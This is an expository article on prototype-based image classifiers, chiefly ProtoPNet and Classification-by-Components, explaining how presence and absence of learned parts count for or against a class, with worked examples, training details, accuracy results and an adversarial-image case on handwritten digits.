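# Positive and Negative Reasoning in Prototype-Based Image Classifiers

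## How a prototype classifier works, and four ways a feature can count

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing parts of the image with reference parts learned in training. Given a photograph of a bird, it outputs a species name and a list of matches. Each match pairs a patch of the photograph with a similar patch from a training photograph and scores how similar they are. An ordinary image network outputs only the name, so explaining its choice requires a separate method, applied afterwards, that approximates the network's computation. A prototype classifier determines the class from the matches themselves, which is why its designers call it interpretable.

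This line of work took shape in 2019. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers on it in leading venues up to 2025, 42 of them about images. The classifiers have been used to identify car models and to detect bone fractures in X-rays, but they are usually tested on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a data set of photographs of 200 bird species. Their explanations mostly show parts that matched, but in some models a missing part raises a class score, and in some a matching part lowers one.

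### From photograph to class score

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) divides the pipeline that most of these models share into three stages. First, a deep network called the backbone turns the image into vectors. The second stage measures how similar those vectors are to learned reference vectors. The third, a shallow classification head, turns the similarities into a score for each class. The numbers below are for ProtoPNet, the founding model of this line of work, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*.

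A prototype classifier might receive a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, cropped to the bird and resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Its backbone maps the photograph to a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each of these 49 vectors is a latent patch. It corresponds only roughly to one region of the photograph, because pixels outside the region also influence the vector.

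A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each class, or 2,000 for CUB. During training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class, so it can show part of an actual photograph beside each match. Some other designs instead use components, which are reference patterns that all classes can share.

For each prototype the model computes the squared distance d² to all 49 latent patches and converts each distance into a similarity:

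s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a tiny positive constant that keeps the value finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is large for a near-perfect match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The 49 values can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to make a heat map of where the match lies. The model keeps only the largest value as the prototype's similarity score. For the sparrow photograph, the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. If ε is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

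Taking the maximum discards position, so a head scores the same wherever it is in the image. Every prototype also gets a score whether or not its part is in the image, because some patch is always the closest. A low maximum is therefore the only sign that a part is absent. The maximum can be low because the species lacks the part or because a branch hides it, and the score doesn't show which.

The head multiplies every similarity score by a weight and adds up the products, separately for each class:

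z_k = Σ_j w_kj · s_j

In this formula w_kj is the weight of prototype j for class k, and the total z_k is the logit of class k. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Suppose the two sparrows were the only classes and each had only its head prototype, with a weight of 1. The logits would be 3.954 and 1.447, and softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 92 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both would not change them. A class can therefore win because its own matches are strong or because something has lowered its rivals' logits.

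When a classifier uses a weighted sum, its prediction need not be the label of the most similar prototype, although Narayanan and Bergen (2024) describe it that way in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a weaker match with a large weight can contribute more than the closest match with a small one.

### Presence and absence, for and against

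A feature can be present in an image or absent from it, and either can raise or lower a class score. Short descriptions of the classification layer tend to mention only one kind of evidence. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, describes the layer as using the presence of a prototype in the image. The table's example is the score for the clay-coloured sparrow, and its two features are that species' head and the yellow wing stripe of a golden-winged warbler.

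| Feature | Effect on the class | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | For | Positive reasoning | The sparrow's head matches |
| Present | Against | Penalty for presence | The warbler's wing stripe matches |
| Absent | For | Evidence from absence | The warbler's wing stripe does not match |
| Absent | Against | No settled name | The sparrow's head does not match |

In a weighted sum with positive weights, the case in the bottom row needs no separate rule, because a missing head adds no points and a class with fewer points loses to a class with more. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) represent all four cases explicitly in *Classification-by-Components*. They call the two cases in favour of a class agreement and the two against it disagreement. They also allow indefinite reasoning, in which neither the presence nor the absence of a feature counts for or against a class.

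The literature uses "negative reasoning" for two different rows of the table. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that a negative weight connects a prototype to a class, so a match lowers that class's score. In *Classification-by-Components*, it means that a class's score rises when a component is not detected. Saralajew and colleagues noted this lack of consensus in 2024. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Chen and colleagues paraphrase theirs as "this bird is of class k' because it is not of class k", which sounds like an inference from something missing, even though points are subtracted only to the extent that a prototype matches. Calling the first *penalty for presence* and the second *evidence from absence* removes the ambiguity.

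Accounts of ProtoPNet differ on whether it has negative weights. Elhadri and colleagues describe its final weights as constrained to be positive. Chen and colleagues' own training procedure starts some of these weights below zero and pushes them towards zero, but they can remain negative.

### What a missing part is worth

In the simplest case, with one part and two classes, Bayes' rule determines exactly how much a missing part should count. Suppose the part is visible in a fraction p of the photographs of class A and a fraction q of the photographs of class B. Seeing the part multiplies the odds of A against B (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) by p/q, and not seeing it multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

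Suppose q is 0.05, so the part rarely appears in class B, and p is 0.6. Seeing the part multiplies the odds of class A by 12, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Starting from even odds, the probability of A rises to 92 per cent if the part is seen and falls only to 30 per cent if it isn't. If p is instead 0.98, seeing the part multiplies the odds by 19.6 and raises the probability of A to 95 per cent, slightly more than before. But not seeing it now multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.95, or about 0.021, and the probability of A falls to 2 per cent. Raising p therefore less than doubles the factor for seeing the part, but makes the factor for not seeing it 20 times smaller.

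Because 1 − q cannot exceed 1, a missing part can never shift the odds towards B by a factor of more than 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.6 that limit is 2.5, however rare the part is in B. A visible part has no such limit, since p/q grows without bound as q shrinks. p measures how often the part is visible in photographs, not how often birds of the species have it. If every bird of a species has a mark on its head, but the head is turned away or hidden behind a leaf in four photographs out of ten, p is 0.6 and a missing mark is weak evidence. A classifier that gives full credit for absences in such a case is overconfident.

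*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a paper on human learning, uses a Bayesian analysis to reach the same prediction, that an absence should count more the less probable it is. It reports two experiments testing whether people's judgements follow this prediction. Saralajew and colleagues cite cognitive research of this kind to defend negative reasoning against the view, which they attribute to Chen and colleagues, that people do not find it intuitive. The disagreement is partly about what "negative reasoning" means, since the defence concerns evidence from absence and Chen and colleagues' model uses penalties for presence.

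The ratios for several parts can be multiplied together if the parts appear independently within each class. Hidden parts often break that condition. A bird that turns its back hides its beak, eyes and throat at once, so a model that applies a separate discount for each counts one event three times.

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, which is the form a classification head uses. Let x be 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is not. The change in the log odds of A against B is

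x · ln(p/q) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = c + w · x

where c = ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) and w = ln(p/q) − c. The left side has one term for presence and one for absence. The right side has only a term for presence and a constant. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, c is −0.87 and w is 3.35. So every image costs class A 0.87 in advance, and a visible part pays back 3.35, which leaves the 2.48 that corresponds to a factor of 12.

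For class B, the signs are reversed. B gains 0.87 when the part is missing and loses 2.48 when it is visible. Equivalently, B starts with a bonus of 0.87 on every image and loses 3.35 when the part is visible. The first description is evidence from absence, and the second is a penalty for presence plus a constant. Both describe the same function, so no test of predictions alone could distinguish them.

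Saralajew and colleagues apply this rewriting to their own component classifier, which uses probabilities instead of the log odds above. Each component k has a detection value d_k between 0 and 1, and the score of a class is Σ_k α_k · d_k + β. The weight α_k is the component's credit for presence minus its credit for absence, and β is the sum of the credits for absence. A component with a credit of 0.2 for absence and none for presence adds 0.2 · (1 − d), which is 0.2 − 0.2 · d. If a class relies on many absences, their credits are combined in β, and the rewritten sum no longer shows how much each missing part contributed.

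ProtoPNet's head has no constant (bias) term, so an image that resembled none of its prototypes would leave every logit close to zero, and softmax would spread the probability almost evenly over the species. If the head had a different constant for each class, it could give one species a higher probability than the others even though the image matched no prototype.

### Earlier models

In psychology, *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposed that people recognise objects by their parts. They divide an object where its outline turns sharply inward and match the pieces to at most 36 simple volumes, called "geons", which include blocks, cylinders and cones. Two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for quick recognition. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup and an arc on its top makes a pail, but taking a maximum over positions discards this difference. Partial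 matches are also possible, so a chair missing one leg is still recognisable. In a footnote, Biederman distinguishes components that the stored representation has but the image lacks from components that the image has but the representation lacks. These correspond to the two "against" rows of the table. The theory inspired the component classifier of Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues.

Prototypes as labelled vectors come from learning vector quantization, a family of algorithms that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s (Nova and Estévez 2015, *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*). Each class has a few vectors, and an input takes the class of the nearest one, with no sum over the vectors. In the basic version, which Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992) document in *LVQ_PAK The Learning Vector Quantization Program Package*, training moves the nearest vector a small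 step towards the input if their classes agree and away from it if they differ. Kohonen and colleagues also warned that raw pixels usually need preprocessing to extract stable features, which the backbone now does. The weighted sum was used earlier in radial-basis-function networks, which date from 1988. These networks compute a value from the input's distance to each of a set of centres, which belong to no class, and add the values up with weights. Saralajew and colleagues show that a prototype classifier with a linear head is such a network on top of a backbone. They count LeNet-5, a handwriting recogniser from 1998, as the first deep model of this kind. Its last layer measures the distance to one reference vector per character, and its designers set those vectors by hand as stylised drawings of 7 by 12 pixels. Each reference vector represented a whole character, as did the prototypes in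 the model that Li and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in 2018. Narayanan and Bergen place that model directly before the step to prototypes that represent parts.

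## 2019: ProtoPNet and the penalty on negative weights

Chen and colleagues moved from prototypes of whole images to prototypes of parts. They first described their network in 2018 and presented the finished version, ProtoPNet, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. While the network learns its prototypes, a negative weight connects each prototype to every class except its own. The last stage of training then pushes those weights towards zero, so they affect the finished model less.

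Training has three stages. The first adjusts only the backbone and the prototypes. The second moves each prototype onto a patch of a training photograph, and the third adjusts only the head.

### Learning the prototypes

The backbone comes from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Chen and colleagues added two small layers on top. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so they rotated, skewed and mirrored them to make about 1,200 per species. The first stage then minimises a sum of three terms:

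CrossEntropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for misclassification. For one photograph it is −ln P(correct class), which falls to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost:

Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min d² between the patches of image i and the prototypes of its own class

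Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min d² between the patches of image i and the prototypes of all other classes

For the photograph of the clay-coloured sparrow, the ten prototypes of its own class and the 49 latent patches give 490 squared distances. The cluster cost uses only the smallest, and training reduces it, drawing that patch and prototype together. The 1,990 prototypes of the other classes give 97,510 distances. The separation cost also uses only the smallest, but with a minus sign, so training pushes that patch and prototype apart.

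These costs affect how strongly a match or a missing part counts as evidence. The separation cost keeps other species' photographs away from a prototype. In the Bayesian example above, that makes q small, so a match strongly favours the class. Neither cost makes p large for every prototype, because a single close pair of patch and prototype satisfies the cluster cost, however far the other nine prototypes are from every patch. Cross-entropy rewards each additional match, but a prototype can still be a reliable sign of its species when present and yet be missing from many photographs of that species, so its absence is weak evidence against the species.

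Throughout this stage, the classification head gives each prototype a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the other 199. Suppose again that the two sparrows were the only classes, with one head prototype each. The clay-coloured sparrow's logit would be 3.954 − 0.5 · 1.447, or 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow's would be 1.447 − 0.5 · 3.954, or −0.53. Softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow 98 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when each prototype counted only for its own class.

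The negative weights are meant to shape the latent space. If a patch of a sparrow photograph lies too close to another species' prototype, the match lowers the sparrow's logit and raises the cross-entropy, so training moves the two apart. Chen and colleagues expected this pressure, together with the separation cost, to produce prototypes of features characteristic of one species and absent from others. The starting weights are nevertheless equivalent to weights of 1.5 and 0, because adding 0.5 to all of a prototype's weights raises every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

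### Moving prototypes onto photographs

After the first stage a prototype is a vector that need not correspond to any photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest latent patch from its own class:

p_j ← the patch z that minimises ‖z − p_j‖², over all training images of the class of p_j

Each species has about 30 original photographs with 49 patches in each, so a prototype has about 1,470 candidate patches. The search has to stay within the class because the prototype is meant to represent a part of that species. If the search matched a clay-coloured sparrow's prototype to a patch from another species, the explanation would show the wrong species as evidence.

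Projection changes the similarity scores, so it could also change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a prediction does not change if projection moves the prototypes only a short distance and the winning class has a large enough lead. Their theorem assumes weights of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −0.5.

*This Looks Like That* (2019) checked what some of the prototypes had learned by finding the image patches closest to them. One prototype's nearest patches all showed the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and another's all showed the body of a lazuli bunting. These are selected examples, and later work cast doubt on such matches. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression can sharply lower the model's similarity score for patches that look alike to people.

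### The penalty and the reason for it

In the third stage the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed, so each photograph is just a list of 2,000 similarity scores. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

CrossEntropy + λ · Σ_k Σ_{j not in class k} |w_kj|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to. With CUB's 200 classes and 2,000 prototypes, it covers 398,000 of the 400,000 weights. The other 2,000, which connect each prototype to its own class, are not penalized. The optimization problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

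An L1 penalty pulls a weight towards zero with the same force whether the weight is −0.5 or −0.001. Some weights can still remain negative, but only where this improves classification enough to offset the pull.

The penalty also ignores the sign of a weight, so it discourages a prototype from supporting a second class just as much as from counting against one. Chen and colleagues open the 2018 version with a bird whose belly might be that of a grasshopper sparrow or a clay-coloured sparrow. A grasshopper sparrow's belly prototype could in principle support both species, but the penalty discourages this, so the clay-coloured sparrow would need its own belly prototype.

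Later descriptions sometimes misstate which weights the penalty applies to. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which adapts prototype models to new tasks, describes the original penalty as applying to the weights of a class's own prototypes. Its own classifier instead uses an L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights but lets them be positive or negative. Prototypes assigned to one label could then also count as evidence for related labels.

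Chen and colleagues say they want the weights near zero so that the model relies less on negative reasoning, which they describe as arguing for one class because the image is not of another. In practice, a negative weight lowers a class's score when another class's prototype is present in the image, so the class benefits from a mismatch with that prototype only by avoiding the deduction.

Other researchers adopted the preference for positive reasoning. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a model that detects epileptic discharges in recordings of brain activity, uses the same penalty and contrasts "affirmative" reasoning, based on distinguishing features, with a process of elimination.

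Chen and colleagues call the sparsity desirable but report no test of whether people find negative reasoning harder to follow, or whether they understand the model better without it. They defend the model's way of reasoning by comparing it to how ornithologists and physicians explain their judgements. None of the conference's three reviewers raised the issue. The closest comment was one reviewer's remark that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something.

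A more practical argument for the penalty requires no assumption about psychology. If every prototype from another class has a weight of −0.5, a full account of one class's score has 2,000 lines, 1,990 of them deductions. If those weights are close enough to zero, a reader can ignore the deductions and read only the other ten lines.

### The woodpecker's scoring sheet

Chen and colleagues illustrate the finished model with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table gives the three matches displayed for the correct species and for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker. Each match's points are its similarity score times its weight.

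| Species | Match | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | First (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Second (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-bellied | **Total, all prototypes** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
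| Red-cockaded | **Total, all prototypes** | | | **16.886** |

The weights have moved only a little from their starting value of 1, so the similarity scores account for most of the difference. Because the similarity formula is logarithmic, small changes in distance affect the score strongly when the distance is near zero. If ε is negligible, the head's score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0015, and the wing's score of 4.392 to about 0.012. The head's squared distance is about one-eighth of the wing's, which raises its score by only about 2.1, the natural logarithm of eight.

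Weights can matter more than they do here. In the 2018 version's example, a Lincoln's sparrow, the wing and body have a match score of 3.758 and a weight of about 1.05, so they contribute 3.938 points. The head's match score is much lower, at 2.282, but its weight is about 1.36, so it still contributes 3.101 points.

The totals are the logits. The red-bellied woodpecker leads the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85, so softmax makes it more than seven million times as probable. That ratio reflects the gap between the totals, but it doesn't establish how often the model is right with a lead this large. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper asked whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to confidence in the prediction.

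The three displayed matches make up 16.929 points (52 per cent) of the red-bellied woodpecker's total and 6.962 points (41 per cent) of the red-cockaded's. The rest comes from each species' other prototypes and from the near-zero weights on other species' prototypes, which can add or subtract points. If 1,990 of these small weights were each −0.001 and the average similarity score were 1, they would together subtract about 2 points, nearly as much as the third red-cockaded match adds.

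This sheet has no line for a missing part. Suppose one red-cockaded prototype represents that species' white cheek, and the photographed bird has no white cheek. The prototype's similarity score is then close to zero. It can't be exactly zero because the backbone's last layer keeps every number in a latent patch between 0 and 1, which limits the distance between the patch and the prototype. With 128 numbers per patch the minimum score is about 0.008, and with 512 it is about 0.002. Multiplied by a weight near 1, that score adds almost nothing to the red-cockaded woodpecker's total. It has no noticeable effect on the red-bellied woodpecker's total either, and wouldn't even if the weight were −0.5.

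A birdwatcher might rule out the red-cockaded woodpecker because the bird has no white cheek. ProtoPNet can also rule out that species by giving it a lower score, but someone reading ProtoPNet's explanation has to infer that the white cheek is missing from a low total or a weak match.

*Interpretability by Design*, a doctoral dissertation (Chen, 2020), describes the network for handwritten digits that preceded ProtoPNet. That network could have raised one digit's score because the image did not resemble another digit. Its head received squared distances instead of similarities, so the signs of its weights had the opposite meaning from those in ProtoPNet. A positive weight made a class more probable when the image was far from a prototype, and a negative weight made it more probable when the image was close. ProtoPNet's similarity score shrinks towards zero as the distance grows, so no weight,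 positive or negative, can make a poor match add much to a class's score.

Even without negative weights, a match can count against a class by supporting a rival. The 2018 version includes a second study, in which the network classifies tumours in mammograms as malignant or benign. Chen and colleagues describe the network as considering evidence for and against malignancy. In their example, the tumour's irregular calcium deposits match malignant prototypes, while the large volume of the deposits matches a benign one. The benign match adds points to the benign total. With only two classes, this has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting those points from the malignant total, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two totals.

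### Accuracy in its time

The main result in 2019 was that a network could show its matches and lose little accuracy. In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 backbone scored 71.4 per cent on full CUB photographs, against 70.4 per cent for plain VGG-16. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored 74.5 per cent and plain VGG-16 scored 76.4 per cent. The plain VGG-16 figures came from another research group, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. Models that also learned from labelled bird parts scored between 73.9 and 76.6 per cent, but ProtoPNet was trained only on species names. On the mammograms it scored 82.6 per cent, against a published 84.0 per cent for VGG-16.

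The 2019 version extends the comparison to six backbones and to Stanford Cars, a data set of photographs of car models, and again reports accuracy comparable to the plain networks. With the VGG-19 backbone, ProtoPNet reached 78.0 per cent accuracy on cropped CUB photographs. Several ProtoPNets combined matched some of the best networks of the time, and a combination of three reached 91.4 per cent on Stanford Cars. Each added network adds its own prototypes, so the explanation gets longer as the accuracy improves.

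Other groups' results show how much ProtoPNet's accuracy depends on the training settings. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) retrained it with the original code and default settings and obtained 75.1 per cent on cropped CUB photographs with VGG-19, about three points below the published figure. A single model with a ResNet-50 backbone reached only 71.4 per cent on Stanford Cars. However, *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that the original design reached state-of-the-art accuracy for prototype models once it compared vectors by angle instead of distance and its settings were systematically tuned. Newer designs have also passed the 2019 results. Wang (2023) reports 93.8 per cent on Stanford Cars for three combined networks of a later design, compared with 91.4 per cent for three combined ProtoPNets with the same backbones.

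## 2019: Classification-By-Components and evidence from absence

Saralajew and colleagues presented Classification-by-Components at the same conference as ProtoPNet. In their model, the absence of a part can count directly as evidence for a class. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they treated negative reasoning as equal to positive reasoning, and they described this as an extension of the 2018 version of ProtoPNet. As far as they knew, no earlier model had explicitly represented a feature as optional for a class.

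Saralajew and colleagues open with the example of the handwritten digit 1. It needs a vertical bar and must have no curves. The serif at the top and the stroke at the bottom are optional, because not everyone writes them. They call such a list of required, forbidden and optional components a decomposition plan. Their model learns a plan for every class, checks which components an image contains, and scores each class by how well the image agrees with its plan.

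### Detecting a component

In the basic version of the component model, each component is an image, unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, so anyone can look at it directly. Training adjusts the component's pixels. The same backbone processes the input image and the components, an arrangement known as a Siamese network, and the model compares the resulting features. This design slows training and, with many components, adds a large number of parameters.

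The comparison gives each component's detection value d_k, which must equal 1 when the backbone produces identical features for the image and the component. In the experiments, this value is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, with negative values set to zero.

Because d_k cannot exceed 1, the model can define absence as 1 − d_k. Saralajew and colleagues treat d_k as the probability that the component is in the image, and 1 − d_k as the probability that it isn't. But d_k is a cosine, which measures resemblance, and nothing in the training ensures that a component is present in 70 per cent of the images where its d_k is 0.7.

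### The probability tree

The model scores a class by following a tree of random choices:

1. Pick one component k, with all components equally likely.
2. Decide whether k is important for the class, with probability P(I).
3. If it is important, decide whether it has to be present, with probability P(R), or has to be absent.
4. Decide whether the image contains k, with probability d_k.

Only the last step depends on the image. The probabilities in steps 2 and 3 belong to a pair of component and class, and multiplying them gives the three reasoning probabilities:

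r⁺ = P(I) · P(R)  (positive reasoning: the component is required)

r⁻ = P(I) · (1 − P(R))  (negative reasoning: the component is forbidden)

r⁰ = 1 − P(I)  (indefinite reasoning: the component is optional)

The three cases cover every possibility, so r⁺ + r⁻ + r⁰ = 1. If a component is important with probability 0.8 and required with probability 0.75, then r⁺ is 0.6, r⁻ is 0.2 and r⁰ is 0.2.

The image agrees with the plan when a required component is present or a forbidden one is absent. For component k, the probability of agreement is r⁺_k · d_k + r⁻_k · (1 − d_k). The class score is the probability of agreement given that the chosen component is important, so the model adds up the agreement over all components and divides by the total importance:

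p = Σ_k [ r⁺_k · d_k + r⁻_k · (1 − d_k) ] / Σ_k (r⁺_k + r⁻_k)

The equal probabilities from step 1 appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Because of the division, a class can score 1 even if all its r⁺ and r⁻ are close to zero, a flaw that Saralajew and colleagues identified in their 2024 paper.

Suppose a model has five components: a vertical bar, an upper curve, a lower curve, a serif and a bottom stroke. For the digit 1, r⁺ is 1 for the bar, r⁻ is 1 for each curve, and r⁰ is 1 for the serif and the bottom stroke, so those two don't affect the score. The total importance is 3. If a handwritten 1 has detection values of 0.9 for the bar and 0.1 for each curve, the score is (0.9 + (1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.1)) / 3 = 0.9.

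Without indefinite reasoning, the nearest substitute would be to give the serif and the bottom stroke each a 0.5 probability of being required and a 0.5 probability of being forbidden. Each would then add 0.5 to the agreement whether or not the writer had drawn it, and the total importance would rise to 5. The same handwritten 1 would score (2.7 + 1) / 5 = 0.74, and even a perfect 1 could score at most 0.8.

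### Four parts of a score

Agreement and disagreement each have a positive part, for required components, and a negative part, for forbidden ones. The four parts always add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the two agreement parts. The table shows all four parts for the digit 1 in the five-component example, assuming a detection value of 0.9 for each bar or curve that is in the image and 0.1 for each one that isn't. The blank image is an exception, with all detection values set to 0.

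| Image | Positive agreement (bar present) | Negative agreement (curves absent) | Positive disagreement (bar absent) | Negative disagreement (curves present) | Score for "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| A 9 with a straight stem | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| An 8 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A blank image | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

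The blank image scores higher than the 9. It has no curves, so it gets full credit for both absences and loses only the credit for the bar. A class with only required components in its plan would give the blank image a score of 0. A class that relies on absences can therefore become the default answer for an image in which the model detects nothing. ProtoPNet has no such default. A reader could not see this problem from the score of 0.67 alone, but can see it from the four parts, because all of the credit is negative agreement.

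The model doesn't apply softmax, so the class scores need not add up to 1. Two classes can both score close to 1 if an image fits both plans, and every class can score low if it fits none. Saralajew and colleagues report promising first results in using the scores to recognise images that belong to no known class. The blank image suggests that this method is limited for classes that depend mainly on what is missing.

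They also compare their model with ordinary neural networks and conclude that those using the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, reason only positively. They reject interpreting positive, negative and zero weights in these networks as positive, negative and indefinite reasoning. Their conclusion is correct for evidence from absence, since an undetected feature has the value zero and adds nothing whatever its weight. But a detected feature with a negative weight still lowers a class score, so these networks can treat a feature's presence as evidence against a class.

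### Training with ten components and with nine

Unlike ProtoPNet, the component model trains everything together, with a single loss:

loss = max(0, p_wrong − p_correct + β)

Here p_wrong is the highest score of any incorrect class, and β is a margin. The loss is zero once the correct class leads by at least β, so it then does nothing to make a plan more complete. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked why the model did not use a log-likelihood loss, the family that includes ProtoPNet's cross-entropy.

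Saralajew and colleagues first tested the model on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with β = 0.3. The components were as large as the images, and the backbone had four layers. With ten components for the ten digits, the model nearly always learned one component per digit. For each class, its own component had to be present and the other nine were optional. The model could have used absences as evidence, but it learned to pick the digit with the best-matching prototype.

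Saralajew and colleagues then reduced the number of components to nine, so at least one digit could not have its own. Nine digits again got one component each, and the 1 got none. The model recognised the 1 mainly by negative reasoning about the component that resembled an 8, with weak positive reasoning from four other components. They explain the use of the 8-like component by the shapes of the digits: an 8 consists entirely of curves and has the most white pixels on average, while a 1 has no curves and the fewest white pixels.

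A 7 doesn't look like an 8 either, so the absence of an 8 can't identify a 1 unless resemblance is measured in degrees. Suppose the score for "1" depended only on the 8 component and were 1 − d. For an image of a 7, the loss is zero only if the score for "7" exceeds the score for "1" by at least 0.3. Since no score can exceed 1, the score for "1" must be at most 0.7, so d must be at least 0.3. The backbone would have to give a 7 a moderate resemblance to an 8 and a 1 almost none. A person who reads the explanation as a yes or no would miss this difference, on which the decision depends.

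Both versions classified about 99.3 per cent of test images correctly, averaged over three runs. Negative reasoning thus replaced a missing component without reducing accuracy, but the version that relied on it was no more accurate than the one that hardly used it. The reviewer who asked about the loss also suggested testing models restricted to two of the three kinds of reasoning, which would have measured what each kind contributes. The main paper reports no such comparison.

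Another reviewer had expected the generic parts described in the paper's introduction but found whole digits. Even with nine components, this reviewer saw a set of digits with one missing. The objection is fair for this experiment. In the opening example, a reader learns that a 1 has a bar and no curves, but from the trained model the reader learns only that the image does not resemble an 8. A third reviewer questioned the choice of MNIST, on which even simple models do well, and asked why the number of components was so close to the number of classes. The summary review from NeurIPS (2019) nevertheless recommended acceptance, calling the idea of combining the presence and absence of components novel and interesting.

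### Drawing agreement and disagreement

A second MNIST experiment came closer to the opening example. Saralajew and colleagues trained models with eight components of 7 by 7 pixels, hoping to obtain four quarter-circles and four straight lines. The components began to resemble strokes, arcs and line endings. Accuracy was about 97.3 per cent, with roughly four times as many errors as with full-size components. The backbone also had two layers instead of four, so the smaller components may not be the only cause.

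These models keep track of position. They detect components at each cell of a 7 by 7 grid and calculate agreement separately for each cell, so a class can require a stroke at the bottom and forbid the same stroke at the top. The class score is a weighted average over the cells:

p = Σ_i α_i · p_i, with Σ_i α_i = 1

In one model, training adjusted the position weights α_i for each class. In the other, every cell had a weight of 1/49. Each class also had two plans, and the better-fitting one determined the class's score.

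Saralajew and colleagues visualize the four parts of the score in two ways. For a heat map, they sum one part over all components at each cell and enlarge the result to the image's size. A map of negative disagreement, for example, highlights places where the model detects something that should be absent from that class. For a reconstruction, they start with a black image and draw each component at its position, with brightness proportional to its contribution. A reconstruction of negative agreement therefore shows strokes that are not in the input image.

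The same methods can display a plan without an input image. Saralajew and colleagues set the detection value to 1 for what a class requires and 0 for what it forbids, then draw the result. The model with learned position weights used very few features. Its plan for a 4 was a corner on the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. Its plan for a 9 was similar, but required the top stroke. The model with equal weights had learned recognisable shapes of whole digits, because it could score 1 only by agreeing at every cell. It also checked for absences, such as the missing top stroke of a 4.

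Neither model quite matches the opening example. With equal weights, a class cannot ignore any region of the image. Learned weights remove this limit, but Saralajew and colleagues conclude that training then finds the easiest way to separate the digits and oversimplifies them. The equal-weight model also gave fairly high scores to wrong classes, because two digits often agree on about half of the coarse grid.

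### A 4 that becomes a 9

Saralajew and colleagues used these pictures to examine an adversarial image, which is altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change the model's answer. They applied an existing method, the boundary attack, to an image of a 4 until each model confused it with a 9.

The model with learned weights gave the original 4 a perfect score of 1. The attack brightened a few pixels where a 9 has its top stroke, which changed a single cell of the detection grid. That cell then showed negative disagreement on the map for "4", because a 4 must not have a top stroke, and positive agreement on the map for "9". The score for "4" fell and the score for "9" rose until the image fitted both plans. The perfect score did not indicate a secure decision, because the two plans differed mainly in that one stroke.

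The equal-weight model gave the original 4 a score of about 0.8. No single cell could determine this model's classification, and the attack instead added noise to the background, which reduced the contrast of the whole image. The maps for "4" showed positive disagreement in the upper part of the digit, where the model no longer clearly detected the required strokes. They also showed negative disagreement at the top and bottom, where the model now detected possible strokes.

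In both cases the maps locate the evidence that changed, including evidence about parts that should have been absent. They don't explain why the backbone responds to a few faint pixels as if they were a stroke. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that both models rely on features that are not robust and that small changes to the background can easily mislead them. The reviewer who questioned the use of MNIST made the related point that feature extraction and component detection looked more like a black box than a simple procedure. Saralajew's doctoral thesis, *New Prototype Concepts in Classification Learning* (2020), again used components to explain an attack, but for proven resistance to attacks it used a different design that replaces single prototypes with sets of them.

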